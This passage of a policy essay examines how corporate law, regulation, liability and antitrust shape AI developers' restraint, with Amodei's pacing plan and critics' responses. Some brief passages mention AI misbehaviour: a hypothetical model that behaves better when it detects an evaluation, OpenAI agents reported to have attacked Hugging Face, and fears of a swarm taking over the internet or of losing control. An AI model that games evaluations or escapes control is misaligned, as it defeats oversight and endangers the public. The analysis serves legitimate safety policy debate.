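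Anthropic's only protection from the Pentagon came from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish a company for its views. Changes to directors' duties or weaker competition would not have protected it.

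## Reforming corporate purpose

A change in directors' duties could still help a board that wants to hold back a model but fears its shareholders. If that fear is what stops boards, companies should behave differently once a legislature removes it. Most American states have already passed similar laws, mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, and researchers have studied what directors did with the extra freedom.

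### Permission and obligation

Some reforms would permit directors to put safety first, and others would oblige them to do something about it.

| Reform | What it would do | Limit it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for safety decisions | Permit directors to sacrifice profit | Law |
| Benefit status for every large developer | Permit sacrifice, and oblige directors to weigh the public's interests | Law, and competition if rival boards also hold back |
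| Board-level AI safety committee | Oblige the board to investigate | None directly, though it may change what leaders want |
| Lawsuits by outsiders or attorneys general | Make an obligation enforceable | None, but it could compel unwilling leaders |

A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, a statute could stop shareholders from winning a case against directors who delayed an AI model after receiving a written report of a serious danger. The directors could then openly admit that the delay would cost shareholders money, as a PBC's directors already can. The statute would be most helpful if it also covered a sale of the company, where the business judgment rule gives directors the least protection. But directors who wanted to release the model could ignore the safe harbour, and managers who only wanted to keep their jobs could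 cite safety to reject a good takeover offer.

A legislature could also require every large AI developer to become a PBC. Delaware law does not say how much weight a PBC must give the public's interests, so this requirement would not necessarily oblige developers to be careful. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on corporate law and AI, observes that the leading labs have all moved towards this form, which settles who has authority over safety decisions but not what they should decide. A single state could not easily impose the requirement, because companies could incorporate elsewhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never became law, would have avoided this problem by requiring large companies to obtain a federal charter.

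A duty that gave harm to outsiders a fixed weight could do much more. In the two-developer game described earlier, each company earns $5 billion if both race and $7 billion if both delay, yet each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Suppose each early release causes $8 billion of expected harm to outsiders, and the law makes both boards count a dollar of that harm as 50 cents of lost profit. Each board then values racing at $4 billion less. If the rival races, racing is worth $1 billion to the board and delaying $2 billion. If the rival delays, racing is worth $4 billion and delaying $7 billion. Both boards therefore delay, and each company earns $7 billion. Any weight above 37.5 cents would be enough. But the directors would have to estimate the harm themselves, and a board that wanted to race could put it at $1 billion.

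*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that state law require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would resemble the audit committees of listed companies. Its members would keep up with the technology's risks, recommend compliance rules to the full board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen describe the committee as serving "the benefit of the shareholders", so the proposal would not need a new corporate purpose. They do not give the committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

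Such a committee could still help if directors approve dangerous releases because they do not understand them. Strine thinks American boards have valued independence too much and knowledge of the industry too little. He recalls that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, protected itself against a fall in its share price through entities funded almost entirely with Enron shares. Its directors apparently did not know this, and Strine thinks they would have seen the flaw if they had made managers explain how the protection would work. A director who cannot follow a report on an AI model's hacking abilities is in much the same position. But the committee will not prevent a release if the directors understand the danger and go ahead because a rival is about to release its own model.

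### What directors did with more freedom

A constituency statute is a state law that lets directors consider employees, customers and others besides shareholders. Ohio passed the first in 1984, during a wave of hostile takeovers. More than 30 states eventually had one, but Delaware never did. Managers who feared takeovers lobbied for these laws, and unions often supported them because new owners might close factories. One Pennsylvania state senator called his state's bill "big business legislation" but argued that it was also progressive because it would protect factory workers.

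The statutes allowed directors to consider groups other than shareholders but almost never required it. Iowa's statute lets directors conclude that the effects on those groups outweigh the financial benefit to shareholders. Only Connecticut's required directors to consider other groups, and in 2010 the legislature changed its "shall" to "may".

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2022) examined how directors used this freedom when they sold their companies. The study covered every sale of a listed company to a private equity firm between 2000 and 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and subject to a constituency statute, excluding states that let companies choose whether the statute applied. Private equity firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs. An earlier study found that employment fell by 13% in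 the two years after a private equity firm bought a listed company. Directors who cared about the staff therefore had good reason to ask for protection for them.

The search produced 110 deals in 17 states. The researchers read the merger agreements and the documents that the companies sent to shareholders.

| Group | What the deals gave them |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A price 30% above the market price, on average |
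| Executives, as a group | A median of $13.1 million for their shares and $8.1 million in other payments |
| Employees | No limit on firing in 97% of deals; pay and benefits protected, typically for a year, in 68% |
| Customers | One promise to respect an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |
| Local communities | A vague promise to keep the headquarters in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or donations in 4% |

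In 94% of the deals, the agreement also barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise that benefited them. The published abstract of *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* calls the few protections "generally cosmetic". For example, the buyers of the food company Heinz promised to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives received about $394 million from the deal, including payment for their shares.

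The directors had time and leverage to ask for more. Half of the negotiations lasted longer than about 170 days, and in 78% of the deals the directors got the buyer to improve its terms. Bebchuk and colleagues consider whether directors misunderstood the statutes, feared Delaware's stricter precedents, worried that shareholders would reject the deal or followed the norms of the time. They conclude that the directors' incentives explain the results better. Some directors may have protected employees by refusing to sell, which a study of completed sales would miss. But a board that feared layoffs could have sold the company with a limit on firing, and almost none did.

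The study has no comparison group of sales in other states, but so few of the deals contained protections that the statutes cannot have produced many. It is less clear how much this tells us about AI companies. Directors who are selling a company may soon leave it, and will seldom have to face the people the new owners dismiss. An AI company's directors expect to stay after delaying a model, and they will have to deal with the consequences if a model they released does serious harm. They therefore have more reason to be careful than the sellers did, but strangers whom the model might injure have no more influence over the directors' pay or careers than Heinz's workers had over those of its executives.

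The one deal under Connecticut's mandatory wording had terms much like those of the other deals. A single case is weak evidence, but Bebchuk and colleagues give a good reason to expect this result. A director can consider employees' interests, as the law requires, and still decide against them.

Twitter's directors had no such statute when they agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo accuse Twitter's leaders of disregarding everyone but shareholders and themselves, despite the company's earlier promises to serve others. A lawyer writing on JD Supra replies that this is unsurprising, because Delaware law lets directors consider other groups only in limited circumstances. That is true of Delaware, but directors in states with much looser laws made nearly the same choice.

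### Innovation under the same laws

Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) found that constituency statutes changed how companies behaved. Using about 160,000 observations, they compared companies before and after their states passed a statute with companies in states that had none. The statutes led companies to file more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. MIT News' *A stake in innovation* reports that both increases were a little over 6%. Kacperczyk's explanation is that workers are more willing to take risks when their companies look after them, and that managers under less pressure over quarterly profits can wait longer for research to produce results.

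These results do not contradict the study of company sales. A statute that makes a hostile takeover harder can give managers more time for research, even if they never use the statute to protect anyone. The innovation study also did not measure whether companies sacrificed profit, and Kacperczyk thinks the extra research helped profits in the long run. At an AI company, more innovation might lead to a dangerous model sooner.

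The benefits are also in dispute. Bouslah, Liñares-Zegarra and Marhfor (2025), in *Stakeholder Orientation and Investment Efficiency*, studied non-financial companies from 1975 to 2019 and found that the statutes made investment less efficient, meaning that companies' spending matched their opportunities less well. The harm was mainly in spending on knowledge, with no significant effect on buildings and equipment. The two studies' results could both be true if managers paid for more research and wasted part of the money. In both studies, the effect of one law is also hard to isolate because many states passed several takeover laws within a few years, a problem critics have raised about research on other such laws.

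### Pledges and benefit charters

The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement announced a new corporate purpose without any change in the law. The chief executives of 187 large companies promised to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita report that most of the chief executives they surveyed had not asked their boards, either before or after signing. They would probably have asked if they had expected the pledge to cost their companies much money.

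By the end of 2020, almost 100 of the companies had updated their governance guidelines. According to a passage quoted in Stuttaford's *‘Stakeholder Capitalism’ a Sham?*, most of them reaffirmed principles that favour shareholders, and none tied directors' pay to anyone else's interests. Board Agenda's *Academic warns that good corporations are bad for democracy* (2021) quotes the two researchers' conclusion that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment". Companies could have treated workers better without rewriting their guidelines, so this evidence is more about what they were willing to put in writing than how they acted.

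Listed PBCs have made a stronger commitment, because their charters change what directors owe. The education company Laureate listed as a PBC in 2017, and the glasses retailer Warby Parker did in 2021. Veeva's shareholders overwhelmingly supported its conversion to a PBC. These companies show that investors will buy shares in a PBC, but they provide little evidence about whether PBCs will make large sacrifices. Shareholders who vote almost unanimously for a new purpose, as Danone's did, probably do not expect it to cost them much. The companies also chose to become PBCs, so even if they behaved better than their competitors, the charter might not be the reason.

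### The illusory promise

Bebchuk and Tallarita think that giving corporate leaders more discretion would do little good and would also cause harm. Leaders who answer less to shareholders may waste the extra freedom. They worry more that if the public believes companies will protect people voluntarily, it will put less pressure on legislatures to pass laws that would actually protect them. In a Wall Street Journal opinion article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggest that some executives may talk about serving everyone partly to "release pressure for stakeholder-protecting regulation".

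The political claim is harder to test than the one about incentives, because nobody can observe what laws legislatures would have passed if executives had said nothing. AI companies only partly fit the claim. Anthropic, for example, has a public-benefit charter and a trust to protect its mission, yet its chief executive has asked for laws that would bind every developer. A legislator who trusts Anthropic might still feel less urgency to pass such laws.

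Colin Mayer of Oxford University, a leading defender of broader corporate purpose, accuses Bebchuk and Tallarita of asking which arrangement is most profitable when they should ask which is best for society. They reply that they too are asking what is best for society, and that his solution fails. They disagree with him mainly about whether directors' motives can change. Mayer wants directors to act as trustees for everyone a company affects, and he sees this as an alternative to outside regulation. He also objects that the company sales took place when boardroom norms favoured shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that even the most recent deals contained no significant protections. But norms may take more than a few years to change, and some founders of AI companies plainly started with different ones.

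Elhauge calls such discretion both inevitable and desirable in the title of his reply. Even if he is right that courts cannot remove it, Bebchuk and Tallarita can still argue that legislators should not rely on it.

Strine agrees that regulation should come first. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, pointing out that investors in tobacco and asbestos kept gains from products whose victims never received full compensation. But he also wants boards to stop paying staff for sales alone and to turn their pay committees into workforce committees that listen to employees' concerns about how companies use AI.

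He also proposes limiting the political danger by letting a company spend money on politics only under a plan that a large majority of its shareholders had approved, and by banning donations to party committees. Companies may promise restraint in public while lobbying against regulation in private, and this proposal addresses that risk more directly than keeping directors' duties narrow would. It would not stop executives from making speeches, though, and the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* protects much corporate political spending.

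Some reformers would change who elects directors. Warren's bill would have reserved board seats for workers' representatives. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that every group a company affects could elect directors, since customers and suppliers are numerous, constantly changing and hard to organise as voters. Workers are easier to organise, but those at an AI company might not protect the public well. OpenAI's staff, for example, owned shares in the business when almost all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

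### Who could enforce a duty to the public

Tallarita has applied his scepticism to AI. He argued in the Harvard Business Review that good governance can help for a while but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). In March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI, Tallarita warned policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves "could be a fatal mistake".

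Tallarita's main concern is who would hold a company to its mission. A donor could write a contract that banned particular transactions, but no contract can specify whom the board should hire as the next chief executive or how it should weigh safety against revenue in a situation nobody foresaw. The board must therefore keep a lot of discretion. At a nonprofit, usually only a state attorney general can sue directors who misuse that discretion, and Tallarita thinks attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to watch closely. He wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and outsiders to have the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission, though he concedes that the problem may have no solution.

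Suppose a state let safety groups sue AI developers. If directors only had to balance the public's interests against shareholders', a judge would defer to almost any informed decision, and the groups would nearly always lose. The groups would do better under a rule that the board must obtain an independent test report and wait 30 days if the report describes a serious danger, because a judge can check whether a report exists and count the days. But a rule that precise is a safety regulation, and it would work just as well for a company whose stated purpose was to make money.

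Outsiders also have their own motives. Musk was running a competing AI developer when he asked a court to hold OpenAI to its mission. A rival could use such lawsuits to slow a more careful company, particularly if the law rewarded successful plaintiffs. A state attorney general has less to gain from delaying an AI company, but may be reluctant to sue a large local employer.

### When a new purpose would matter

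With the limits defined earlier, permission to sacrifice profit changes a decision only if the cost of restraint, *k*, satisfies

*L* < *k* ≤ min(*C*, *I*, *S*, *W*).

A safe harbour makes a difference only when the sacrifice is larger than the law now allows, but small enough that the company can still compete, investors and staff will tolerate it, and leaders are willing to make it. It would have achieved nothing in the starting example, because competition stopped the company well before the law would have. To benefit from a safe harbour, a company needs high rents, patient investors, staff who will stay and leaders who want to use their freedom.

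Alphabet and Meta, both ordinary corporations, come closest to having the money and control needed to give up profit. If Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would withhold its best model for a year purely for the public's sake and would never recover the cost, investors could not vote him out. Their best hope would be to sue, as the Dodge brothers did, but a safe harbour could defeat the suit. Zuckerberg has given little sign of wanting to withhold a model this way. The leaders who say they want such freedom are mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already changed their charters and have less profit to spare.

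If one developer pulled far ahead and began to earn large rents, its board could afford a long delay, and whether the delay happened might then depend on what the law allowed. If a company's leaders do not want to wait, legal permission will not help, and only an obligation specific enough for a court to apply could make them. If that obligation covered only one developer in a close race, its customers could move to a competitor.

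## Regulation that binds every competitor

A developer that waits out of caution can lose customers to its competitors. A government can reduce that loss by making the competitors wait too, which also forces careless companies to take the same precautions, whatever their leaders think of them.

### What a common rule changes

In the hypothetical three-month delay, requiring rivals to wait as well cut the net cost from $3 billion to $1 billion. The remaining $1 billion is a real loss, because some customers would go without a new model for three months.

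The rule also weakens investors' threats. When a careful developer delays alone, an investor who objects can sell its shares and buy its rival's, which should gain value as the rival picks up customers. When the rival has to wait too, switching achieves much less. A new investor also can't demand that the company drop the delay, because dropping it would be illegal.

Investors can still take their money out of the industry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, attributes the fall to the prospect of new rules, though other worries may have contributed. But investors who object to an industry-wide rule have to complain to legislators, since no single company can remove it.

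A common rule can work regardless of leaders' consciences if breaking it costs more than it earns. In the earlier two-developer game, racing earns a company an extra $3 billion if its rival races and $1 billion if its rival waits. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $6 billion to deter a company that expects its rival to race, but only $2 billion if it expects the rival to wait. Reliable inspection therefore helps both by raising the chance of a fine and by giving each company a reason to trust that the others will comply.

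Leaders who care only about profit might even ask for such a rule, because both companies in the game earn more when both wait. Corporate law would reinforce the rule, since Delaware's courts do not let directors break the law to make money.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the coolant in most refrigerators and the propellant in most spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

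The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost much more, so few customers would have bought them while any company still sold CFCs. DuPont also belonged to an industry group that lobbied against stricter limits.

DuPont changed its position in 1986. British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments were negotiating a treaty. The company came out in favour of international limits, stepped up its research and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

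In February 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. The company's chief executive replied early in March that the evidence did not justify stopping production of CFCs. Within three weeks, an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

The timing suggests that a common rule mattered more than the promise. DuPont kept selling CFCs for over a decade after making it, and invested heavily in substitutes only once it expected its competitors to need them too. But the phase-out it announced went further than the treaty then required. The new evidence, the fear of lawsuits and the hope of leading the market for substitutes could all have contributed to that decision.

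AI is a harder case. Refrigerators can run on a different gas, but a customer who wants the most capable model has no equally good substitute. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic earns nearly all of its revenue from its models. A few companies made CFCs in large factories, and scientists could measure the gases in the air, but a developer can hide a training run much more easily. Governments could also point to a hole in the ozone layer that had already appeared. With AI, they would have to restrain developers before the worst of the predicted harm happened, or the rule would come too late.

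### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Disclosure | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents | Only what the developer has promised in its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Almost none |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Technical documents, a summary of training data and serious incidents | Developers must reduce serious risks, and regulators can order a model off the market |
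| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary audits | Voluntary |
| Federal statute | None | None |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to a voluntary promise. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes its reasons. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company that expected to earn an extra $1 billion by racing.

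New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as transparency legislation and argued that the dangers now called for binding rules.

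The European Union's AI Act goes further. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them from theft, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The European Commission can demand further precautions, require a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is enough to matter in the two-developer game. But the Act has no fixed waiting period, and a developer that disliked an order could keep selling the model outside Europe.

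Congress has not passed a comparable law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord created no binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

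The new Congress will have stronger proposals to consider. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats are promoting, would require a permit for advanced AI work. The worst violations could bring 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

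Democrats take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected vetoes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this obstacle because he thinks it will push Congress towards lighter rules.

### Amodei's plan

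Anthropic's chief executive has asked for much stricter rules than any of these American laws contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that this process could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

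His plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

His second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes most of the details.

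| Proposed rule for every frontier developer | What Anthropic does meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a new model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Submit models to mandatory testing, with government power to block their training, internal use or release | Allows outside testing but makes the final decision itself |
| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access of employees | Has begun doing so |
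| Wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete halt. He thinks it would be infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also does not think companies can solve the problem alone, because "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public.

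Anthropic's chief executive wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days his company will accept alone. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition matters to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes it to pressure from investors and the race with other developers. But the proposal doesn't bind Anthropic until a legislature adopts it, so 60 to 90 days may overstate the wait its leaders would happily accept.

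Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the shorter wait. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that loss by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

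Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the effects with a model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic's delay has the smallest effect on when dangerous AI arrives, although it attracted the most attention.

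### Karpf's criticism

Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei sincerely fears what AI might do but puts his commercial ambitions first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic prepared to list its shares despite that fear. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt practices Anthropic already has.

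Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has to admit its supervisors and the government can fine it, while Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing. They will also work beside employees who earn far more, and many may hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while depending on it for business. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR, which Amodei named as an example, "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

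Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposal would keep evaluators independent by requiring that they have no financial ties to the developer, and by using a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Those safeguards would answer much of Karpf's complaint if Congress enacted them, but until then his description of the voluntary version is accurate.

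He also thinks existing agencies could do more. He cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively without waiting for the industry's preferred statute.

### Small companies and foreign ones

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $68 billion of revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

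Legislators can exempt smaller companies, as California does, though an exempt company might still build something dangerous. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting small developers that are not working at the frontier. The five principles also favour different companies. Mandatory testing suits companies that already have large safety teams. A waiting period would probably be hardest on the leader, because a company with weaker models would have nothing new to stop using and could catch up.

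Even a rule that entrenched the leading developers could make them safer in one respect. With fewer competitors, they would earn larger rents, and Roe's theory implies that they could then afford more voluntary restraint. But customers would pay higher prices, and the companies would not have to spend the extra profit on safety.

A common rule may not reach foreign competitors, which weakens it. Suppose half of the $2 billion that went to rivals in the hypothetical delay went to foreign developers. A rule covering only American companies would then reduce the delay's cost from $3 billion to $2 billion, instead of to $1 billion. American developers would still have to obey the rule, but they would have a stronger argument for repealing it.

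The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by requiring its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. The EU's rules similarly cover foreign companies that want European customers. But customs checks cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model from abroad.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on exporting chips to China, blocks on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and better protection against the theft or copying of American models. Slowing China down would give American developers more time to be careful. Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Even if he is right, a domestic rule could prevent American developers from pushing each other into carelessness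 while their lead lasted.

### Slow regulators

AI models can change completely in the time Congress takes to pass a bill. Amodei's June essay compares politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei accepts that regulators often know too little to make good decisions. He says Anthropic first supported disclosure laws for this reason, since rules written in 2023 might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or withdraw models.

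An agency could adjust the rules faster than Congress could. Under the November proposal, for example, officials could make the waiting period much longer than 90 days. That flexibility would also give them more power to punish companies they disliked. The Pentagon has already used a supply-chain designation against Anthropic, and an administration with legal authority to block releases could hurt a company even more. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would still give the government that power, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products.

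### Gaps that a rule leaves

Some dangers will appear before any agency has a rule for them. The Montreal Protocol allowed DuPont's replacements for CFCs, but many turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to cut back the main group, hydrofluorocarbons, until 2016.

AI developers will usually find new dangers first, because they can study a model for months before anyone else sees it. Suppose a tester notices that a model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, but the law requires tests only for hacking and biological weapons. The company could legally pass the required tests and not report the finding. A board that thinks its duty is to make shareholders as rich as possible may see no reason to do more, since the courts' ban on breaking the law for profit doesn't cover the use of loopholes.

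This revives part of the case for reforming corporate purpose. Elhauge argued in 2005 that even the best laws are imprecise and arrive late, so society also relies on managers' moral scruples and on social pressure. The directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept a loss to close a gap the law has left. They also have less excuse to lobby, as DuPont's industry group once did, against a law that would close the gap for everyone.

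Competition still limits what companies can do beyond a common rule. A developer that spends three extra months investigating a danger outside the rule is acting alone again and bears the full $3 billion cost. But if the regulator is likely to extend the rule to everyone within months, the company can expect to bear the disadvantage only until then. Purpose reform is therefore more promising alongside a common rule than in place of one, although Bebchuk and Tallarita would worry that companies' promises to act well voluntarily might delay the rule.

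A careful company can also help spread a new precaution before the law requires it. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

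### Making shareholders pay for harm

Liability law could discourage dangerous releases without specifying how long companies must wait. In the hypothetical delay, the company loses $5 billion in sales and saves an expected $2 billion on accidents. The delay also spares outsiders $8 billion of expected harm. If the company had to compensate them in full, the delay would save it another $8 billion and leave shareholders $5 billion better off. Directors could then approve the delay on financial grounds alone.

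The company would not have to expect to pay the whole amount. If victims recover a fraction *f* of their losses, delay is profitable when

2 + 8*f* > 5,

so *f* must be above 37.5%. A court needs to know only what harm occurred and who caused it, while the developer uses its own knowledge to decide how much testing is worthwhile. A careless rival in the same country would face the same law, and a bigger expected bill.

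In practice victims may recover much less than 37.5%. Someone whose hospital lost its records in a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Lawsuits can take years, and by then the managers who approved the release may have sold their shares. Shareholders also cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a catastrophe did $5 trillion of harm and the developer was worth $500 billion, at least nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people.

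Much also depends on what victims must prove. Under negligence law, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A developer could argue that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors did, which would be a poor excuse if they were all racing. American judges have some freedom to reject that argument. In a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless. Strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would avoid the argument but might discourage some useful releases.

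Democrats are preparing bills on AI companies' liability as well as on testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Amodei wants both kinds of law. He would keep liability based on fault, and would not let companies escape it merely by complying with safety regulations. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. Keeping liability would also help cover gaps in regulation, since a developer that passed every required test could still owe damages if it ignored a danger its own staff had found.

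## Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

In the two-developer game, both companies earn more if both wait than if both race. They could get that result without a regulator by signing a contract to wait, but antitrust law may forbid the contract. Antitrust law limits restraint by requiring the companies to keep competing, and it is separate from the law on directors' duties.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

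Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They decide what is unreasonable in two main ways.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, under the "rule of reason". They study the market and ask whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means they are automatically illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. If three steelmakers agreed to shut their furnaces for three months, they would lose even if they proved that the air had become cleaner.

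A safety argument may not help much under the rule of reason either. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that a court would accept that competition itself is too dangerous for the AI industry. If he is right, a court might disregard the $8 billion of harm that the hypothetical three-month delay spares outsiders. He sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers.

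A company that pauses alone does not break Section 1, because it has made no agreement with anyone. That remains true if its rivals notice and independently decide to pause too. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay therefore raises no Section 1 problem by itself.

### A pause that a failed test sets off

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an earlier and longer paper by Felstead, sets out its five steps:

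1. Evaluators test each developer's models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

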